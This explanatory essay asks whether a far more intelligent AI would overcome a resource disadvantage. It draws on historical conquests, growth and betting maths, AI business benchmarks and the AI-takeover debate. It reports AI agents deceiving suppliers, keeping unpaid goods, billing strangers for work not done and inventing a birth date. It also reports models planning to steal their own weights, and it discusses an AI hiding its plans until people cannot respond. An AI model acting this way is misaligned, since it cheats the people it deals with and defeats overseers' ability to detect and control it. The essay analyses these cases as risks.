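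The most common objection is that disease made the conquests possible. The order of events in Mexico gives some idea of how much disease mattered. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519 and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The city's people drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520, killing hundreds of them. Both events happened before smallpox reached the city. Smallpox then killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, and Cortés captured the city in August 1521. Cunning, weapons and allies got him into Tenochtitlan without the help of disease, but they weren't enough to keep him there.

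In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor some years before Pizarro reached Cajamarca. Two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro arrived. Pizarro took advantage of the division but had not caused it. After readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease, he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

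His third case is partly a reply to this objection. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with small forces, even though the people there had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But Albuquerque took ports that he could attack and supply by sea, which is much easier than ruling an inland empire.

Local allies made the Spanish forces much larger. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. Europeans probably made up no more than a few per cent of the besieging army. Pizarro's successors also relied on peoples the Incas had conquered. Of the explanations for these conquests, alliances leave the most room for cunning, since Cortés had to persuade the Tlaxcalans to join him after they had fought him. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons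 to attack the Aztecs, and they may have thought they were using him.

Weapons mattered most at Cajamarca. Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, and 168 Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings with horses, steel swords and a few guns. They killed thousands of people without losing a man, which no plan would have let them do with wooden clubs. They also used cunning, arranging to fight the attendants instead of the army and seizing Atahualpa, the one man whose orders the army obeyed.

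Even this plan owed more to experience than to unusual intelligence. The Spaniards had spent decades conquering the Caribbean, where they had learned to take rulers hostage, and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico. Atahualpa had no comparable experience of Europeans. In 1536, when the Incas knew the Spaniards better, they besieged them in Cusco for months, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

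People also remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. A fair estimate of what a small, well-armed force could achieve has to include failed expeditions like this one.

Cunning therefore seems to have been most important in taking the two emperors hostage and in building Cortés's alliance. Cunning is much harder to credit for the final defeat of the Aztecs, when Cortés had a huge allied army and his enemies were dying of smallpox. The conquests show that a small group can gain control of far more resources than it brought, if it finds people willing to fight beside it.

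### Faster targeting with old information

Knowledge of the enemy can go out of date, and faster analysis doesn't correct this unless someone collects new facts. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

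Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

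If the only problem was that the records were old, better reasoning about them could at most have raised doubts, and someone would still have had to check what the building was being used for. If officials ignored warnings, they had the facts they needed but judged them badly. Speed could make both problems worse, because a military that selects targets faster than it can check them will act on more old information.

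### The narrow range of human intelligence

We can't learn from these wars what would happen if one side were far more intelligent than the other. The Spaniards and the Aztecs, like the Americans and the North Vietnamese, differed in weapons, wealth, knowledge and organisation, but had much the same ability to reason. Beckley's measure of schooling doesn't help, since years in school are a poor guide to how well a general plans.

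Using records of wars and conquests to learn the effect of much greater intelligence is like studying chess games between players rated 1500 and 1600. We could learn that an extra rook usually wins, and we might reasonably conclude that skill matters little by comparison. But we couldn't tell from those games how many of the players would lose to the chess engine Leela even if they started with an extra rook.

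## How far better thinking turns into more resources

Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers and eventually led an army of tens of thousands. A shortage of resources holds back a cleverer side only until it can acquire more, so a lot depends on how fast better thinking produces money, machines or allies. Small advantages compound, so a poor side can overtake a rich one surprisingly soon. But most work includes steps that thinking can't speed up, such as waiting for deliveries, running trials and finding customers. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI agents improved quickly at jobs clients gave them, but they usually lost money when they ran a real business.

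### How long a poorer side takes to catch up

Suppose the richer side starts with R times as much as the poorer one. The poorer side's resources grow at a rate g and the richer side's at a lower rate h, so after t years they have multiplied by e^(gt) and e^(ht). The poorer side catches up when e^(gt) = R × e^(ht), which gives

t = ln(R)/(g − h).

The rates g and h are continuous, so a side that grows 50% a year has g = ln(1.5), or about 0.405, and one that grows 3% a year has h = ln(1.03), or about 0.030. If the first side starts with a thousandth of the second's resources, it needs 6.91/0.376, or about 18 years, to catch up. The table gives the years needed against a rival that grows 3% a year.

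| Poorer side's growth | 10 times poorer | 1,000 times poorer | A million times poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 6 | 18 | 37 |
| 10% a year | 35 | 105 | 210 |
| 5% a year | 120 | 359 | 718 |

The growth rates matter much more than the starting gap. Making the gap a thousand times larger only doubles the wait, from 18 years to 37, while cutting growth from 50% to 10% raises it from 18 years to 105.

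The poorer side stays weak for most of that time. After nine years it is still about 34 times poorer, and a rival that noticed the trend might well be able to stop it. But a more skilful side doesn't have to match its rival's resources. In Tullock's formula, a side with four times its rival's skill has an even chance with a quarter of the resources, and it would reach a quarter almost four years before it reached equality.

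Growing by 50% a year for 18 years is the difficult part, because it multiplies the original resources by about 1,500. A firm that grows quickly in one small market may run out of customers long before then. Its rivals may also copy whatever works, which raises h.

### How information becomes growth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast a gambler can grow his money with a given amount of information. The gambler has a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. The wire is noisy, so each report is right with probability q.

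Betting everything every time gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler goes broke at the first wrong report. Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of the money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so in the long run the number of doublings per bet is

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f).

This is highest when f = 2q − 1, where it equals

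G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Kelly recognised this as the rate, in bits per bet, at which the wire carries information. A perfect wire carries one bit per bet, so the gambler's money doubles every time. A wire that is right half the time carries no information, so the gambler should not bet.

With q = 0.55, the best plan is to bet 10% of the money each time. G is then about 0.0072, so the money typically doubles every 138 bets and grows a thousandfold in about 1,380. With q = 0.6 a thousandfold gain takes about 340 bets, and with q = 0.51 it takes about 34,500. When the edge is small, doubling it makes money grow about four times as fast.

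A gambler who bets once a week would need more than 26 years to place 1,380 bets, while one who bets ten times a day would need less than five months. A general who fights one big battle a year can't compound a small edge in judgement the way a trader can.

Luck still matters after 1,380 bets, when the gambler has about one chance in six of having less than 25 times the original stake and a 3% chance of having lost money. Overconfidence does more damage than bad luck. If the gambler bets 20% of the money each time, long-run growth falls to about zero, even though every bet is favourable.

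The gambler must also be able to reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. If his probability of winning each bet is q = 0.55, he would gain ten cents per bet on average and need about 10,000 bets to gain $999.

The biggest practical obstacle is that large bets worsen the bettor's own odds. Many racetracks pool all the bets and share the money among the winners, so every extra bet on a horse lowers its payout per dollar. Suppose other people have bet $1,000 on each of two horses, and our gambler knows that one of them has a 55% chance of winning. Even if the track takes no cut, betting more than about $222 on that horse loses money on average. A gambler with more than about $2,200 therefore can't bet a tenth of it profitably. Kelly thought the same thing probably happens in the stock market.

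So judgement makes money only when a player knows something that prices don't already reflect. As with scouting in Blotto games, it doesn't matter whether the player observed it or worked it out. There may be little left to work out in markets where many clever people already trade.

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. About two and a half weeks later, two were ahead and the other four had lost 30% or more. One short run per model is weak evidence about skill, and better models have come out since. But Kelly's arithmetic predicts large losses like these for traders who bet too much.

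### Small edges over many decisions

Gwern applies similar reasoning to decisions in general. By the Elo formula, the best chess engine of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, intelligence may have little effect on any one decision a person makes, but over a lifetime luck tends to cancel out and the advantage of greater intelligence remains.

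Advantages can also multiply within a single project. A scientist's output might be the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity. If a project has ten stages and a team does each one 10% better than its rivals, it produces about 2.6 times (1.1^10) as much as they do.

A small edge takes a very long time to close a large gap. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about a third more after 30 years, which is a huge sum for a billionaire. An investor with the same edge who starts with a thousandth of a rival's wealth would need about 740 years to catch up.

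Repetition also magnifies mistakes. The gambler's errors were independent, so they partly cancelled out. An AI agent that misjudges one kind of customer may make the same mistake with every such customer, and its losses will add up as steadily as another player's gains.

### What happens when thinking is only part of the job

Suppose a job takes ten days, five of them for planning and five waiting for parts. Even with instant planning, it still takes five days, so output can only double. More generally, if thinking takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, output rises by a factor of

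1/(1 − s + s/k).

As k grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − s). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If thinking is half of the job, the limit is 2, and making the thinking ten times faster already gives 1.8. The limit is 10 if thinking is 90% of the job and 100 if it is 99%.

The formula assumes the rest of the job stays the same, which may be wrong in the long run. A cleverer planner might find a design that needs half as many parts and therefore half the waiting, which would double the limit. It might also do a job that nobody could do before at any speed, which the formula doesn't cover.

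A modest gain in output can greatly increase growth when a firm's profit margin is thin. Suppose a firm earns $100, spends $97 and reinvests the other $3. If better planning raises its earnings to $103 at the same cost, it has twice as much to reinvest. So a tight limit on how much planning can raise output doesn't always tightly limit growth.

A side can also choose where to earn its money. One that thinks unusually well would do better to start with software than with shipbuilding.

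### Amodei's list of limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He offers the analogy of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better without a bigger accelerator. The third is intrinsic complexity, including chaos. The fourth is constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments,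 which have slowed the spread of nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last is the laws of physics, which restrict how densely engineers can pack transistors on a chip.

Amodei imagines AI that works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. That would make a field about 5 to 9 times as productive if thinking were 90% of the work, and 1.8 to 2 times as productive if thinking were half.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, but he expects AI to find ways around most of them over time, though not around the laws of physics. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and one that lacks data might design an instrument to collect it. He says the main question is how fast this happens and in what order.

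Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human imperfections and existing laws and institutions constrain it more than Amodei thinks. Neither side offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement. The answer partly depends on how much people want what the AI provides, since governments can approve a treatment in months during an emergency but can take many years otherwise.

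*Limits to Learning* goes further, arguing that nearly all useful knowledge comes from trial and error, which individuals then copy. Many European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt local animals or build igloos, as the Inuit did. The explorers were no less intelligent, but the Inuit had inherited the results of many generations of experiments. The essay adds that AlphaGo Zero could surpass what humans had learned about Go over centuries in days only because it could play against itself as often as needed. Nobody can practise taking over a market or a country this way, because there is no perfect simulation of either.

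That is a good reason to doubt that any intelligence could succeed at something completely new on its first attempt. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could learn a lot from trials people have already run. Biologists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences called CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. For much of that time they probably lacked the idea more than the data.

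### Running a simulated shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has made the most direct measurements of how well AI turns thinking into money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the company's first simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up.

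Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. It also deals with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. The best score had risen by about $822 a month.

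Astra multiplied its money by 31 in a year, but it couldn't have repeated this the following year, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, gives Andon Labs' calculated estimate that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 a year. Astra reached about a quarter of that, so better decisions could still earn much more. But even an agent with perfect judgement would soon have more cash than it could use on one machine. To keep growing fast, it would have to buy more machines, which the simulation doesn't allow.

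Thinking also costs money. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in computing for GPT-6 Astra, more than the $500 it starts with. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 and averages $14,428, or 93% of Astra's average. Subtracting computing costs shrinks Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381, so most of what Astra gains over Sol goes to the extra computing.

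Models that do better on general tests don't reliably make more money. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182, though the margins of error are large enough that the difference could be chance. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came only twelfth. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also worked out that it was in a test, recalled details from the paper about the test, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trick. That suspicion was partly correct but didn't improve its sales.

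Some of the money came from cheating. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had invented. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. These tricks move money from suppliers to the model without producing anything, and they might not work for long on real suppliers, who can share information or sue.

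Andon Labs also let three models run machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Each made between 12% and 27% less than it did alone, even Sol, which won three of the four games.

### Running a real business

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested these skills with real customers in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that Claude could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase lost money because mistakes added up and customers talked it into discounts. The second phase went better, but the team had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the division of work all at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better model.

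Andon Labs also helped set up an AI-run vending machine for the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's reporters manipulated the AI into giving away its whole stock, and the machine's business went bankrupt. Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco was losing money in September 2026 and had almost no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In the largest recent test, three of the strongest public models could choose what business to run. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 small companies, five each for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and every one lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and a website. It also reports that in just over three days from November 30, the businesses made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742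 in total, not counting the cost of computing.

Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mainly of funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203. Neon lost $256.

Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698. That would have cut its total loss from $1,013 to about $70, ignoring the cost of delivering the extra orders.

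Other obstacles had little to do with intelligence. Websites asked for a date of birth, which an AI doesn't have. Fable refused to invent one, while Neon twice made one up and carried on. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf and sent 21 requests for human help, which the rules didn't allow. Many new businesses run by people would also have lost money in their first 77 hours, but nobody tested this.

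In two earlier experiments, models also struggled to find customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand a working phone app. It made several good changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing, and the experiment lost $447. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the test with seven models, $300 each and 72 hours. They also earned nothing. One model billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another sent mass emails to job seekers. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, so they didn't use all the thinking they had.

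These results give a low estimate of how fast current AI can turn a small sum into a larger one by itself. They don't show much about how well a patient agent would do if it had a year to work, a reputation and a person to sign forms.

### When someone else brings the work

AI does much better when it doesn't have to find customers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects, and the best agent matched or beat a human professional's work on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

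Fable 5.2 could match professionals on two in five freelance projects, yet a few weeks later it lost money on all five businesses of its own. A freelance client has already decided what to buy, described it and set aside the money. Much of the remaining work is thinking, so better models show the largest gains on this kind of work.

AI models still fall short on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the group's index of general ability.

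When AI made one stage of software production much faster, output rose much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

If we treat the 180% increase as coding becoming 2.8 times as fast, the bottleneck formula 1/(1 − s + s/2.8) = 1.3 gives s ≈ 0.36. Coding would then be about 36% of the work behind a release, and infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56%. This estimate is rough, since some of the extra activity may have been trivial and some may lead to releases later. AI may also take over testing and design, which would raise s.

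Downloads depend on how many hours people have to use software, so if a thousand firms all write code faster, they may mostly take users from each other. One firm that gained the same speed alone could do very well. Results for a whole industry therefore understate what one side could gain over its rivals.

Scientists report a similar bottleneck. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. The survey relies on what scientists remember and believe, but a growing backlog is what we would expect if AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

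### Telling what holds a task back

Amodei suggests some questions for judging whether a field is short of intelligence or of something else. One is whether the same few people keep making the important discoveries. If they do, skill probably matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Other questions are whether someone could have made a discovery years earlier with the knowledge and tools of the time, and whether it came from a small, cheap project or a huge one.

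He thinks the answers point to intelligence for the tools that drive biology, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope. He estimates that about one major discovery of this kind a year accounts for over half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make ten times as many. But his examples are all successes. We would also need to know how many equally clever people worked on equally promising ideas that failed when tested.

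Mathematics and programming depend mostly on thinking, since a computer can check a proof or run a program at once. Many freelance projects also depend mostly on thinking. Drug development depends more on trials, because researchers have to test even a perfectly designed medicine in patients for months or years before they know it is safe. Materials and equipment limit particle physics and chip manufacturing. Selling depends on other people, who have to notice a product, trust the seller and want to buy it.

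Money can remove some of these obstacles. A side that earns enough from software can buy laboratories, hire salespeople or pay for a factory. It will have much more trouble using money to shorten a clinical trial that takes years, or to win the trust of people who have reason to fear it.

How quickly a poor but clever side catches up therefore depends on how much of the economy runs mainly on thinking. Suppose it starts 1,000 times poorer than a rival growing 3% a year. If it grows 50% a year, it will have a hundredth of its rival's resources in about six years. If it then runs out of work that depends mainly on thinking and grows only 5% a year, it will need another 239 years to catch up.

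## Whether a superior AI would necessarily prevail

A poor side that has to earn its resources in ordinary markets may need decades or centuries to catch up with a rich one. People who expect a superior AI to defeat humanity argue that it would find a faster way, and that we shouldn't feel safe just because we can't see one, since a much better thinker will see things we miss. Their critics answer that in some positions no faster way exists.

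In this debate a superior AI, or superintelligence, is one with far more computational power than any person or organisation. It prevails if it gains control over what happens and people can't take that control back.

### The argument step by step

Robert Miles thinks it is pointless to go into the details of a fight with a superior AI because, as titotal quotes him, "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". An amateur playing a grandmaster can't say which move will lose the game, but should still expect to lose.

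In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make a similar comparison, expecting superintelligences to crush humanity as easily as chess programs crush the best human players. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, and Nate Soares is its president.) The book includes a story about how this might happen, but according to a review on Astral Codex Ten, it is only an example, since nobody can know the actual path.

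Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Someone builds an AI with far more computational power than any person or organisation.
2. The AI pursues a goal that people would try to stop it from reaching.
3. From the AI's starting position, at least one course of action would defeat them.
4. The AI finds such a course and completes it before people can stop it.

We can grant the first two steps here, because the question is what would happen if they were true. The second doesn't require the AI to have feelings. A review of the book in Lawfare compares such goals to a chess engine behaving as if it wants to win. One reader of Erik Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective doubts that an AI would try to conquer the world, since staying alive is much easier. But an AI that only tried to stay alive would be safe only while people left it alone, so it might still want the power to stop them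 from interfering.

Miles's comparison supports step 4 but assumes step 3. When both players have full armies, the outcome depends only on who finds the better moves, so a grandmaster can beat an amateur. But a grandmaster with only a king and eight pawns can play perfectly and still lose to a competent opponent.

Chess ratings predict the winner only if both sides start with the same pieces. With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish most of the time. To predict the winner of an unequal contest, we need to know how much better one side is and how far behind it starts, and the grandmaster comparison covers only the first.

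### Reasons to think a winning path exists

The defenders' other arguments are mostly meant to support step 3. One is that the real world offers far more possible moves than a board does. A comment on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay about the limits of superintelligence, suggests comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go in order of how rich their strategies are. A perfect player has no advantage over a careful child at noughts and crosses, but a large one at chess and Go. If the pattern continues, the advantage should be even larger in real life.

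The pattern probably continues, but that doesn't mean a better player can overcome any handicap in a rich enough game. Go has vastly more possible positions than chess, yet the world's best player still beat KataGo with a two-stone start. People also have more options outside a board game, such as cutting off an AI's electricity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superior AI to invent technology that people haven't imagined. Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles, gives the example of a tenth-century builder who wants to cool a house. The builder might think of diverting a stream through the house, but would never think of air conditioning. Even if the builder had the exact plans for an air conditioner, someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature wouldn't expect it to work.

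*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that known physics limits what anyone can invent, and that an AI would still need an energy industry with equipment to extract and transport energy. When the chess program AlphaZero taught itself to play, it rediscovered openings people had used for hundreds of years and found no secret shortcuts. According to the essay, an AI designing fusion power plants would likewise run simulations and experiments as people do, only more efficiently.

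These two positions are compatible, because an air conditioner would have astonished the builder even though it breaks no law of physics. The practical issue is how long the AI would need to build and test what it invents. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a more intelligent researcher learns more from each experiment and can run experiments faster and more of them in parallel. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish whether the work would take a week or ten years. The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

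Speed also matters, but a fast AI may have to get the physical means to act from the people it is competing with. One reader of titotal's essay suggested that such an AI would see people much as we see plants, but gardeners control plants partly because they have hands and tools.

The ability of AIs to copy themselves may matter more than superior intelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no cleverer than people could defeat us, because they could quickly rival humanity in number and resources.

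By a rough calculation, the machines used to train an AI could then process as much text as millions of workers. Language models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman suppose that a worker reads or hears about 5,000 tokens a day and that future AIs will train on about a trillion. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing as processing one in ordinary use, so machines that trained such an AI in three months could process three trillion tokens in the next three. About 6.7 million workers would read or hear that much in the same time.

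This doesn't mean the AI could do 6.7 million people's jobs. Current models often write thousands of tokens to solve one problem, which lowers the number of useful copies, but they also train on far more than a trillion tokens, which raises it. The company that trains the first AI of this kind will probably have enough machines to run a great many copies. But the company owns those machines, so the copies can keep working only if it lets them or they can get computers elsewhere.

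The best argument that a superior AI would prevail is that it may be able to choose when a conflict starts. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to bide its time and hide its plans until nobody could respond. A chess player who starts without a queen can't postpone the game until the queen comes back, so the argument undermines any simple comparison with handicap chess.

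Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers often retrain their models and replace them within months, and a rival might act first. An AI that attacked only when sure of success would win every conflict it started, just as careful states win the wars they choose, but it might never get a chance to start one.

### Hoel's unwinnable game and titotal's inference

Hoel describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a player starts with whatever they already have and must conquer every nation alone without dying. He argues that no strategy can win this game consistently, however intelligent the player. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which humanity's bases cover the entire map and the superintelligence has only one drone, a basic worker, which can do nothing to change the outcome.

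Hoel is right about that game, which shows that intelligence can't overcome every disadvantage. It is much less clear whether an AI would be in the drone's position, because the drone has no allies, can't persuade enemy units to change sides, and faces a single player who controls everything else.

Another reader objected that Hoel's claim depends heavily on the word "consistently". Genghis Khan and Alexander came close to conquering the world they knew, though both started with large resources. If an AI could win once in twenty attempts, Hoel's claim would still be true, but few people would find it reassuring.

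Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. The same reader replied that a plan may work in any weather, which fits what we know about steering chaotic systems.

titotal draws a more cautious conclusion from handicap chess, that some disadvantage in resources must be too large for any intelligence to overcome. titotal doesn't claim to know what would count as an extra queen in a war with an AI. It would have to be much more than 30% more people, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered. Secrets, inventions and betrayal would also favour the cleverer side. But if people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI that people could control might also help them defeat it.

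Chess results have since shown that the limit is easy to misjudge. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero would play at a rating of about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. The Leela bots now break even without a queen against blitz players rated nearly 2400. Fast games explain part of the difference, but the estimate was still far too low, even though people have studied chess for centuries. We should expect larger errors when we guess how many soldiers or data centres would make up for an AI's better judgement.

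### People have AI too

Barak and Edelman argue that a hostile AI would have to compete against people with AI tools of their own. They distinguish AIs that pursue long-term goals from those that do short, checkable jobs, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. On their account, people lose control only if AIs with long-term goals are much more useful than short-term ones in several key fields. They doubt that long-term AIs will have this advantage, because better reasoning helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They compare a company run by an AI with a competitor that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. They expect AI to be much better than people at engineering but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive.

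As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, higher than about 80% of men. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, higher than about 88%. They say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1%.

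The same data also count somewhat against them. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, and heads of companies with 25 to 249 scored 0.6 above, so higher scores went with larger companies. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

The business tests of late 2026 fit their prediction better, since Claude Fable 5.2 was much better at freelance projects than at running companies. But those tests were short, and Fable is a current AI rather than a superior one, so the pattern may not last.

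One commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan to work, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every long-term plan would fail. That would be necessary to prove people safe, but not to show that an AI's victory isn't inevitable.

The human half of the team may also stop contributing. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess engines regularly beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero, presumably because the people no longer added anything. If planning a conflict turned out to be like chess, a contest between people with AI tools and an AI would effectively be one AI against another, and the people would have to be sure that their AI was on their side.

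In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, they say, because people calculate too slowly, but few important tasks depend on that kind of speed. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will.

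Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think people can stop it from gaining much power, for example by giving each system access only to what it needs and automatically halting it when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such limits would hold against a superior AI.

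This distinction resembles the one between computational power and resources and is useful for the same reason. But better thinking can also help an AI gain power, so the distinction doesn't determine how long a capable AI would remain weak.

### Whether the AI starts poor

A real AI would start with much more than one drone. It would run on its developer's computers, with electricity and staff to maintain them. It could use these resources without owning them. By 2026 companies had given AI agents shops to run and bank accounts to spend from, and the American military was using AI to help select targets.

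The critics can reply that people can take this access away. The organisers of the business tests, for example, could have closed the agents' bank accounts at any time. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people are slow to trust AI with dangerous work. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex system, for detecting sepsis, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

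These examples are from before 2026, and AI use has grown a lot since. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret. That is a serious gap, since access to weapons could matter more than access to a lot of money.

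Acquiring resources through honest work would probably be too slow for an AI that started with very little, since it could need decades to catch up even if its resources grew 50% a year. So the near-term danger comes mainly from the resources people let AI use, or those it can take.

### Whether people would notice in time

titotal's argument depends on people discovering a hostile AI early. One reader replied that detecting deceit is itself a battle of brains, so the AI's advantage would apply there too. *Can we just pull the plug?* adds that AI companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies didn't take those models offline. They found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the model wasn't competent enough to succeed.

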